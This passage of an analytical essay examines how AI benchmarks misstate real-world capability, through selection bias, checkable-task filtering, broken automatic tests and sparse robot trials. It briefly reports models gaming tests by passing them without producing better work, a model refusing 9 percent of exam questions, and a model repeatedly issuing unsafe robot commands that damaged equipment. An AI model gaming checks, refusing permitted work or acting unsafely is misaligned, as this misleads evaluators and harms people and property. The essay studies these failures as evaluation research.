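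Management received only 1.4 percent of the matches, although Wang and colleagues classify 88 percent of its work as digital. Legal work is 70 percent digital and received 0.3 percent. The summary also counts 676 management tasks, which would be 3.5 percent of the matches, not 1.4 percent. Either share is small, since management employs about twice as many people as computing.

The computer filter alone therefore can't explain the pattern. Wang and colleagues attribute it to "methodological convenience", meaning that designers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. That is plausible, but the counts also fit other explanations. For example, most people who build benchmarks can program, and code is unusually easy to obtain.

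The 88 percent figure also deserves some caution because a language model labelled each O*NET task as either digital or physical, with no third option, and a task such as supervising legal assistants is not clearly either. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) warns that a task may look suitable for AI but depend in practice on physical access, live interaction or responsibility for the consequences. Some of management's digital work may be missing from benchmarks for such reasons.

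Benchmarks are just as concentrated in the skills they test. Their tasks draw heavily on two of O*NET's work activities, getting information and working with computers. When Wang and colleagues weight employment by each activity's importance, these two account for 3.1 and 2.4 percent of it. Very few benchmark tasks involve interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs.

### What counts as covered

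Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5 percent of the work-domain paths that Wang and colleagues derived from O*NET and 85.4 percent of the skill paths. A path runs from a broad category to a narrower one. These percentages match 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 skills. If that is how the count works, a whole job family counts as covered when a single task matches it. Coverage is higher for skills because they are generic. One task can involve several skills, and O*NET's descriptions often don't specify whether a person exercises the skill on a computer or by hand.

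A different mapping rule can give a different result. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned ten times as many benchmarks, 452, to the same 41 activities but reached only 24 of them (59 percent). It lists the other 17, which are physical and managerial, as having no public coverage. Its rule is generous elsewhere, counting 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others", including general exam questions and a translation test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, instead assigns each of its tasks to a single job family, but acknowledges that generic tasks such as organizing files could belong to several.

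Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published later in 2026, applies a stricter rule than the study by Wang and colleagues. It counts an O*NET task as covered only if a language model has matched at least five benchmark items to it. By this rule, 29 benchmarks cover 5 percent of tasks (924 of 18,797). Coverage is higher when measured by occupation, where 23 percent (208 of 923) have at least one covered task, or by job family, where it reaches 73 percent (16 of 22). Using a language model's estimates of how long workers spend on each task, Mercor concludes that 90 percent of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

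Mercor sells evaluation and training services, so it has a commercial interest in finding a large gap. Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million, partly to bring its evaluations to more businesses. But Mercor discloses three ways its map understates coverage. Its list of benchmarks is incomplete, it limits how many can come from one job family, and it leaves out benchmarks that models have already mastered. The map can also overstate coverage, because Mercor's rule gives a trimmed item as much credit as a complete one. Five made-up kitchen claims, for example, would make part of the adjuster's job look covered.

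The choice of benchmarks may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about whether benchmarks focus on economically valuable work. Wang and colleagues found that benchmark effort corresponds poorly to economic value. Mercor found that, among tasks exposed to AI, benchmarks are more likely to cover those in occupations with a larger total wage bill. For instance, they cover lawyers' tasks well but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks. However, Mercor had selected benchmarks for economic realism and capped the number per job family because software and research tasks are so common. Its list was therefore already tilted towards valuable work outside software.

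### Can software stand in for other work?

Software is useful in almost every other field, which is one defence of all these programming tasks, but Wang and colleagues say that general software benchmarks miss much of what is specific to those fields. They grant that better software engineering could speed up other kinds of work, and *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* describes software engineering as something of an incubator for agents elsewhere. An insurer, for example, could have a model write a program that calculates payouts for thousands of claims, but someone would still have to tell the program whether each pipe had burst suddenly.

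The defence combines two claims that need different tests. One is that models can do other work by writing code. Researchers could test this by giving the same model office, legal and management tasks with and without the ability to run programs, and asking experts to mark the results without knowing which were which. Running programs would probably help a lot with reconciling accounts but only a little with settling a dispute with a builder.

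The other claim is that training on programming improves abilities, such as planning and finding errors, that carry over to work involving no code. Comparing successive commercial models can't settle this, because developers improve their programming data and everything else at the same time. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model further on programming and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then compare them on expert-marked tasks from fields outside both copies' extra training. If the copy trained on programming also did clearly better at management tasks, scores on a benchmark full of software tasks would be better evidence of management ability than the benchmark's coverage suggests. If it did better only on tasks that a program can check, software scores would be weak evidence about the work that the filters remove.

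## How far a filtered sample can mislead, and in which direction

The six filters distort a score only if the model does better or worse on the tasks they remove than on the tasks they keep. Even a slight difference can matter a great deal. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived a formula that gives the exact error for any sample, random or not.

### Meng's identity

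Take a finite population of tasks. For each task, record the model's result and whether the task is in the benchmark (1 if it is, 0 if it isn't). Then

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population in the benchmark. The middle term is zero if the benchmark contains every task, and it grows as f shrinks. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the results across the population. If the model succeeded at every task, σ would be zero and any single task would give the correct success rate. For results scored 0 or 1, σ is largest, at 0.5, when the model succeeds at half the tasks.

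The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between whether a task is in the benchmark and the model's result on it. Meng calls this the data defect correlation. If it is positive, the benchmark has too many tasks that the model can do, and the score is too high. If it is negative, the score is too low.

Suppose the population has 10,000 tasks, the model succeeds at half of them, and the benchmark contains 500. Then f is 0.05, the middle term is √19, or about 4.36, and σ is 0.5. With a correlation of only 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 4.36 × 0.5, or about 0.109. The model therefore scores about 61 percent on the benchmark, compared with 50 percent across the population.

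This takes very little skew, too little to notice by reading the items. The benchmark contains about 305 of the 5,000 tasks the model can do (6.1 percent) and 195 of the 5,000 it can't (3.9 percent).

A random sample of 500 tasks would typically miss the truth by about 2 points. A random sample of only about 21 tasks would do as badly as this benchmark, since (0.5/0.109)² is about 21, so the benchmark's effective sample size is about 21. In Meng's own example, data from a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election suggested a correlation of about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, the answers of 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as those of a random sample of 400.

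A correlation of 0.05 is larger than it sounds, because a small sampling fraction limits how large the correlation can get. In the example with 10,000 tasks, it can't exceed 0.23, the value it reaches when the model can do every item in the benchmark. If the population had a million tasks, a benchmark of 500 couldn't produce a correlation as high as 0.05, so it is risky to apply a correlation from one population to another. The ratio of the inclusion rates is easier to apply across populations. If tasks that the model can do are 1.56 times as likely to be included, and the model can do half the tasks, the score is about 61 percent for either population.

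The identity is pure algebra, so it holds however the tasks got into the sample. But the sample must be part of the population and, as Meng stresses, the recorded results must be right. Benchmarks often violate both conditions. The trimmed kitchen claim is not one the insurer actually handles, and automatic tests sometimes pass work that an expert would reject. Such errors are separate from the one in Meng's formula and may add to it or offset it.

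### Why more items of the same kind don't help

Suppose the designers double the benchmark to 1,000 items, choosing the new items the same way as the first 500. The model again succeeds at 61 percent, so the error is still 11 points. In the formula, the middle term falls from 4.36 to 3, but the correlation rises from 0.05 to about 0.073, so the product stays the same. The correlation would stay at 0.05 only if the new items were less skewed than the old ones, with the model succeeding at about 54 percent of them.

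As in the landline poll, a larger sample shrinks the error bars but not the bias. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 57 to 65 percent with 500 items and from 58 to 64 percent with 1,000, and both exclude the true value of 50. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

Nobody can estimate the correlation from the benchmark alone, because it contains no excluded items to compare with the included ones. Meng could calculate it for the election because officials had counted the votes. *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes the same calculation for surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, using official vaccination figures as the truth. The surveys had overestimated uptake (*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, 2021).

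For AI, the closest equivalent to an election result would be a random sample of tasks from the target population, marked by experts. The sample wouldn't have to be large. In the worked example, 100 random tasks would have a typical error of 5 points, less than half that of the 500-item benchmark.

### Checkable tasks are easier to train on

The preference for checkable tasks probably pushes scores up. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a moment to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Preparation, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of test cases, can make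 checking easier.

Wei's verifier's rule, or verifier's law, is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results correlate closely with answer quality, and answers can be ranked from better to worse. A model trained by reinforcement learning can then make a huge number of attempts and get reliable feedback on each. Wei notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet all of these conditions except the last, and that benchmarks that didn't would have struggled to become popular.

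METR's observation that automatic grading serves both benchmarks and training amounts to two causal paths:

- checkable → cheap to grade → included in a benchmark
- checkable → automatic reward → used in training → model succeeds

Whether a task is checkable affects both its chance of being included in a benchmark and a model's chance of succeeding at it, so inclusion and success are correlated even if no developer has ever looked at the benchmark. This makes the problem harder to fix than leaked questions. Suppose a fifth of the tasks in the target population are checkable, and a model succeeds at 80 percent of those and 40 percent of the rest. Its true success rate is 48 percent, but it scores 80 percent on a benchmark of checkable tasks. It still scores 80 percent if the designers replace every item with a new, secret one that is also checkable.

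Wei's evidence for the rule is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and AI has gone on to solve them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if hardly any popular benchmark was hard to verify, there is no comparison group for judging whether AI masters hard-to-verify tasks more slowly. The rule also has clear exceptions. A polite email has no answer key, but chatbots were writing good ones before reinforcement learning with automatic rewards became common. Developers can also train on uncheckable tasks by using ratings from people or from another model. The better these ratings work, the smaller the gap should be between checkable tasks and the rest.

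Developers can also aim their training at the skills a benchmark rewards. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, makes this point about time horizons. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Most of those tasks came from a collection whose topics are public, and many of the candidate tasks were cybersecurity contests or exercises in training machine-learning models. A developer could buy similar tasks from a data vendor and train on them. Solving one or two more of the 14 would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

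Companies have commercial reasons to care about these skills, and OpenAI has openly said that it targets them in its coding models. The essay does not accuse companies of targeting them to look good on METR's graph, and the selection bias would be the same whatever their motive. If a suite consists of the kinds of work that developers are trying hardest to automate, its scores will tend to overstate how well models do other work.

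### Designers discard what models can already do

Other choices push scores down. A benchmark can't distinguish between models that all get full marks, so designers look for items that models get wrong. Trick questions are an extreme case. Epoch AI mentions that some models suggest walking when asked how to get to a nearby car wash to have the car cleaned. The mistake is real, but a collection of such questions is weak evidence of how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, and Epoch AI suspects that the questions have limited practical relevance.

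The best-documented case is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of expert knowledge. Phan and colleagues collected very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. Several leading models attempted each question before its writer could submit it. A question was rejected if the models answered it correctly, and a multiple-choice question went forward only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. After two rounds of expert review, 2,500 of these became the public benchmark, and Phan and colleagues kept a further set private.

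Of the models tested on the full public set, OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 8.0 percent, while GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores are "partially by design". Comparing GPT-4o's score with random guessing shows how strong the filter was. About 24 percent of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options. If they all had exactly five, a program that guessed at random on those and got everything else wrong would score 4.8 percent.

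A difficulty filter also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models solve 80 percent of the other 970. After filtering, 194 sound questions and 30 faulty ones remain, so the faulty share rises from 3 percent to 13 percent. Expert review should catch some of the faulty questions, but it may not catch them all. Phan and colleagues cite a July 2025 analysis by Skarlinski and others, which concluded that about 30 percent of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

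Filtering also lowers the scores of the models used as filters relative to other models. Suppose two models each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, with no relation between which ones they miss. If the designers discard every question the first model gets right, it scores zero on the remaining 500, while the second scores about 50 percent. A newer model can therefore look much better than an older one partly because it wasn't used as a filter. Filtering with several models, as Phan and colleagues did, reduces this effect because the remaining questions are hard for many models.

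Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have since risen a lot. According to a web summary also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent when it could search the web and run code, so tools account for some of the increase. Scores also depend on who runs the test and which settings they use. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53 percent in an independent test in mid-2026, although it refused to answer 9 percent of the questions.

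Even so, most of the rise must reflect real improvement, since tools added only about 8 points for Mythos Preview and several models had previously failed the questions. The gain on unfiltered questions may be smaller, because a model that already answers 85 percent of ordinary exam questions correctly can gain at most 15 points on them.

### Biased levels and biased trends

Many benchmarks have both biases. Phan and colleagues rejected questions that models could answer, but also banned open-ended questions and required short, easily verified answers. Which bias is larger depends on the benchmark, the target population and the models tested, so it can change over time. The bias from difficulty filtering usually fades as new models overtake the ones the designers used, while the bias from training can grow as developers produce more training tasks of the same kind.

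An invented benchmark, made up of checkable tasks that defeated the models of its day, shows what can happen:

| | Benchmark score | Success rate in the target population | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 10% | 40% | −30 points |
| One year later | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two years later | 90% | 60% | +30 points |

After one year the score is correct, but the benchmark shows progress of 40 points a year when progress in the target population is 10. Anyone who confirmed that the score was correct and then extrapolated the trend would greatly overestimate future progress. The error in measured progress is the difference between the score's errors at the start and end of the period, so a benchmark that was always 20 points too low would measure progress correctly.

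A filtered sample can also understate progress. Once a score is close to 100 percent, it can hardly rise further, even if models continue to improve at tasks outside the benchmark. Someone who looks only at the newest benchmarks, each filtered against the latest models, will see low scores every year and may conclude that little has changed.

Time horizons have no upper limit of this kind, but their trend still depends on which tasks are in the suite. *How to game the METR plot* also suggests that the exponential trend is an artefact of the curve METR fits. In the discussion of the essay, a METR employee tried a different curve and still found exponential growth. That is a good answer to this concern, but no curve fitted to the same tasks can show whether models are improving as fast at work the suite leaves out.

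The direction of the bias on Humanity's Last Exam may already have changed. In early 2025, o1's score of 8 percent almost certainly understated how well it handled expert-level academic questions in general. By mid-2026, the models that had screened the questions were long out of date, but the test still excluded open-ended questions. Mythos Preview's score of 64.7 percent with tools could therefore well overstate its ability to do academic work as a whole. Phan and colleagues had cautioned that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously.

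## Automatic tests compared with expert judgement of the same work

A model may do better on checkable tasks than on uncheckable ones for reasons other than checkability, because the two groups usually also differ in length, field and how much background the model needs. A cleaner comparison is to have a program and an expert grade the same piece of work, so that any systematic difference between their grades comes from the method of grading.

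Software suits this comparison because many projects already use both methods. Automatic tests check whether the code works, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge a change into the official code. Comparing the two can show what tests miss in work that has tests, but not how models do on work that no program can mark.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR published a comparison of this kind using SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 repair jobs. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. METR asked them to review as usual but to overlook missing tests, an exception that favoured the models.

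Reviewers can also reject good code, so METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a rate of 34 percent gets an adjusted score of 50 percent.

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score with the adjustment (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points below without it. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58 percent of the time and satisfied the maintainers about 23 percent of the time. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39 percent of the AI changes that passed, compared with 68 percent of the human ones. METR reports that roughly half of passing changes would not be merged, even after the adjustment, though these averages put that share at just over 40 percent.

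The human baseline is the least certain part of the calculation, though this uncertainty is unlikely to remove the gap. The 68 percent figure is based on 47 changes, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points that METR's error bars leave out. The gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55 percent and about 30 if it were 81 percent. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the old human changes, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

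The gap was only partly a matter of taste. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. METR got very similar results with a more lenient standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80 percent of the way to being mergeable.

METR's main caveat is that the models had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after getting comments. METR does not claim that models cannot write mergeable code, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the problems. The study is strong evidence that a 60 percent score does not mean a model can resolve 60 percent of real issues unaided, but it is much weaker evidence about what a developer and a model could achieve together. It also covers no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025.

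### A smaller study with a stricter standard

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues came from METR's trial of AI tools with experienced developers and had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the tests written for the original human solutions 38 percent of the time. Its time horizon was about an hour, and with β set to 1, the time-horizon formula predicts 43 percent for a task of 1.3 hours. When marked automatically, the model did nearly as well on these real issues as its benchmark result predicted.

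METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and found that none were ready to merge, even the four that had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one did not correctly implement the requested change.

Four changes is a small sample. If 39 percent of passing changes were mergeable, as in the later study, a sample of four would contain no mergeable changes about 14 percent of the time. The standards also differed, because this time missing tests counted against the model. METR also notes that both projects have stricter requirements than much other software.

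Marking each change only as mergeable or not also hides how close it was to being mergeable. METR guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each change that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. If that very rough estimate is right, the model did useful work on these issues even though it scored zero for mergeable work.

### Tests that reject good work

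Automatic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark intended as a more realistic successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automatic screening flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. In a parallel review, with five software engineers on each task, the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken.

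Many of the faulty tests rejected working solutions because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. A developer writing a test for a particular fix can easily do this by accident, for example by checking the name of a new function when another name would work. Other tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. In 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1 percent.

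An earlier OpenAI audit found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified and also found that benchmark material had leaked into training data (contamination). OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it has now withdrawn that recommendation.

Models pass some of the broken tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70 percent, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests probably account for some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the original solution in training.

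METR's March study also looked for valid work that the automatic tests had wrongly rejected. The maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one of those issues. With so few issues, the true rate could still be as high as 19 percent.

The two kinds of error can be combined in one formula. Let t be the share of a model's work that experts would accept, a the share of acceptable work that the tests reject, and b the share of unacceptable work that they pass. Then

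score = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b.

Suppose the tests reject 10 percent of acceptable work (a) and pass 40 percent of unacceptable work (b). A model whose work is acceptable 30 percent of the time scores 27 + 28 = 55 percent, which is 25 points too high. A later model whose work is acceptable 90 percent of the time scores 81 + 4 = 85 percent, which is 5 points too low. The error changes direction because the later model produces less unacceptable work that the tests can wrongly pass and more acceptable work that they can wrongly reject.

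In this example the score rises by 30 points while the true rate rises by 60. As long as the error rates a and b stay the same, imperfect tests understate progress. A score can rise faster than expert acceptance only if at least one error rate changes, for instance because models get better at passing tests without producing equally better work. Training that rewards models for passing tests could cause this.

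### Is progress slower by the experts' standard?

In METR's March study, acceptance adjusted for the human baseline rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be zero. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score. Without the adjustment, the overall difference was 15.5 points a year and much clearer. METR treats these results as weak evidence of slower progress, which seems right because the study covered five models and the result changes with the choice of models and projects.

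Test scores can overstate or understate the progress between successive models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 issues in the study and Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's changes. Many of the changes that newly passed the tests had poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4, but the quality of its code was better.

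### Messier tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) kept the automatic grading and compared different kinds of task. Whether the trend holds for less tidy work matters because, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes, people often share the time-horizon graph and suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

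Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks in METR's suite on 16 "messiness" factors, meant to capture how real work differs from test problems. The factors included whether the task was novel, whether resources were limited and whether the environment changed while the model worked. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But success rates rose at similar speeds when the researchers split the tasks into a messier and a tidier group, with no sign of a plateau in the messier group.

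This is evidence that lower performance need not mean slower progress. But a program could score every task in the study, even the messiest, so neither group included work without an automatic test. The study also covered only models from early 2025 or before.

Kwa and colleagues also tested models on issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these issues as the maintainers, who knew the code. The models' success rate was in line with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A one-hour time horizon measured with contractors could therefore correspond to only a few minutes of a maintainer's work.

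### Why trends are sturdier than levels

Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the trend than in any single model's time horizon. If a suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by varying the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The analysis did not test whether METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks. If they did, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

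These checks concern errors within one suite, but the trend can also differ between suites. Using models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. The gap may be due to human time estimates that were too short for the easier SWE-bench tasks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

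A constant doubling time for AI time horizons doesn't necessarily mean constant progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

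### The November 2026 update

METR's latest results, which Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026, cover both checkable and hard-to-score tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

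Models are also improving on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR had rated models' designs for new AI evaluations "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". The bar is presumably lower than usefulness, since METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Ratings like these show that models have improved, but they don't measure how fast, so they can't be compared with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

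OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compared how well models did on real tasks from OpenAI employees and on METR's original suite. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse on the employees' tasks. But those tasks were both harder to do and harder to verify, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to grading.

Even checkable tasks are becoming difficult to use. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours. The interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because models could already do nearly all the tasks in the suite. Adding longer tasks is expensive, since having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled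 work.

Combining expert judgement with a test score can take much less time than having experts mark every answer, because they can review a sample. Suppose a model passes the tests on 300 of 500 items, and experts accept 36 of 60 passing answers chosen at random. The estimated share of acceptable work is then 60 percent of 60 percent, or 36 percent, with a standard error of about 4 points. At half an hour per answer, the review would take 30 hours. This estimate assumes that the tests never reject good work, so the experts would also need to check some of the failures.

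## Physical, interpersonal and tacit-skill tasks

Experts can review a sample of answers only if the work can be sent to them, and much of the loss adjuster's work cannot. Some of it is physical, such as feeling under the sink for damp, and some is interpersonal, such as bargaining with a builder without losing his goodwill. She can also often tell a burst pipe from an old leak before she can say how. This relies on what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words.

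Benchmarks contain little of any of this. Wang and colleagues class only two of their 43 agent benchmarks as physical and two as social.

### Why these tasks resist testing

After each robot trial, someone has to reset the scene, and objects may have broken. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the hardware half of its robot benchmark small because of equipment costs, running time, the labour of resetting scenes and the danger. Robot arms also sag and cameras drift out of calibration over repeated trials, so later trials test the robot under slightly different conditions.

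The danger can also distort the results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, stopped testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real robot arms because it repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment. They declined to treat the remaining trials as an official result. A table of completed evaluations would therefore omit the model because of the behaviour a buyer most needs to know about.

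Tests that involve people are even harder to reset than physical ones. A builder who has caught one model in a lie will treat the next one differently. The result of a negotiation with him also may not be clear until he does the work or fails to do it.

Tasks that rely on tacit skill are much harder to benchmark when the standard for judging them is tacit too. Nobody can write down exactly how hard to grip a ripe tomato, but a benchmark can include the task because anyone can see whether the tomato was squashed. In contrast, an experienced manager may know that a colleague handled a grieving customer badly without being able to state a rule that the colleague broke. No answer key exists for that judgment, and two managers who reach the same verdict may give different reasons.

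### How researchers test a robot

A policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. For most RoboDojo tasks, developers train their policies on 100 recorded demonstrations of the task. Eight simulated tasks have no demonstrations, because they test whether a policy can apply its skills to something new.

In simulation, software lays out the objects, clutter and lighting from a stored random seed, so that every policy faces the same scenes. The policy acts until it succeeds or runs out of time, and a program checks where the objects ended up. With 50 attempts at each of 42 tasks, there are 2,100 trials.

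The hardware test has 18 tasks on three types of two-armed robot. A frame holds the arms, cameras and lamps in fixed positions. Before each trial, an operator moves the real objects until they line up with a transparent picture of the intended layout. Three evaluators then score the trial without knowing which policy they are watching. Each policy gets ten attempts per task, or 180 in all.

In July 2026, the best policy in simulation completed 8.8 percent of trials, and the best on hardware completed 12.8 percent. Human experts controlling the robots remotely completed 76 percent in simulation and 100 percent on hardware. The same arms could therefore do the tasks, but the policies did not control them well enough.

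### How wide the error bars are

*PhAIL* (2026), another benchmark on real robots, reports that 10 to 20 attempts per task is usual in the field. At a success rate near 50 percent, ten attempts give a 95 percent margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026). A hundred attempts reduce the margin to about 10 points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 380.

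Comparing two policies takes even more trials. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that success rates of 60 and 70 percent over 20 trials may differ only by chance. By the usual formula, detecting a real difference of that size with 80 percent probability requires about 356 trials of each policy. If a trial and its reset take five minutes, that is about 30 hours per policy for a single task.

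Averages over many tasks are more precise. With RoboDojo's 180 hardware trials, the score of its leading policy, π0.5, has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But π0.5 succeeded 23 times and the runner-up 13 times, and if the trials are independent, chance alone could plausibly produce that gap. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) measured how much scores vary by chance by drawing small samples from 2,700 simulated trials of one model. With six attempts at each of 54 task variants, 95 percent of the scores fell between 30.7 and 38.5.

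More trials don't always provide the evidence a claim needs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that researchers need to test a policy on many objects to show that it can handle unfamiliar ones. A hundred trials with one new mug only show how well the policy handles that mug. Training adds another source of error, because running the same recipe twice produces two different policies. A 2025 study of multitask robots, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, used 50 real trials per task, policy and condition, far more than usual. Its error bars still leave out the variation between training runs, which would have been very expensive to measure.

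### Whether simulation predicts real results

Simulated trials can be run in large enough numbers to make up for the shortage of real ones, if their results agree. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies on the same nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and on a real robot. The average correlation between simulated and real success was 0.40 for the simulator SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. Agreement also depended on what the researchers varied. The policies ranked in the same order in VLA-Arena as on the real robot when the wording of instructions changed, but the two rankings were unrelated when the lighting or image quality changed.

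Five policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A single correlation of 0.79 from five points has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99.

*RoboWorld* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 0.989 over eight policies. Its simulator is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see next. The figure comes from a comparison with *RoboArena* (2025), in which evaluators at many sites compare pairs of policies on real robots. RoboWorld re-created RoboArena's own trials from their opening camera images, so the result shows that a simulator can cheaply repeat a test people have already run, but not how well the scores carry over to other tasks.

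RoboDojo's simulated and real-world leaderboards give a rough idea of how well simulated scores predict performance on different physical tasks, because Chen and colleagues deliberately did not pair the simulated tasks with the real ones. For the ten policies on both leaderboards, the rank correlation between success rates in simulation and on hardware is about 0.63, with an interval from roughly zero to 0.9. π0.5 came first of the ten on both, while InternVLA-A1 was eighth in simulation and second on hardware. Simulated scores seem to have some predictive value, but not enough to choose between two policies in the middle of the list.

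### What robots can do now

BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulated benchmark of 1,000 household activities, in which a robot moves around a house and uses both arms. Its 2026 challenge used 100 of them, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), a trial counts as a full success if every goal condition holds at the end, and otherwise earns the fraction that hold. The time limit is 1.5 times the average time people took when they controlled the robot remotely.

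Their entry came ninth, with full success in 27.3 percent of trials. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics that reached 45.4 percent. Progress since 2025 has been quick. Larchenko's team raised its partial-credit score on the 50 tasks shared by both years' challenges from 0.26, the winning score in 2025, to 0.37 with its trained policy alone.

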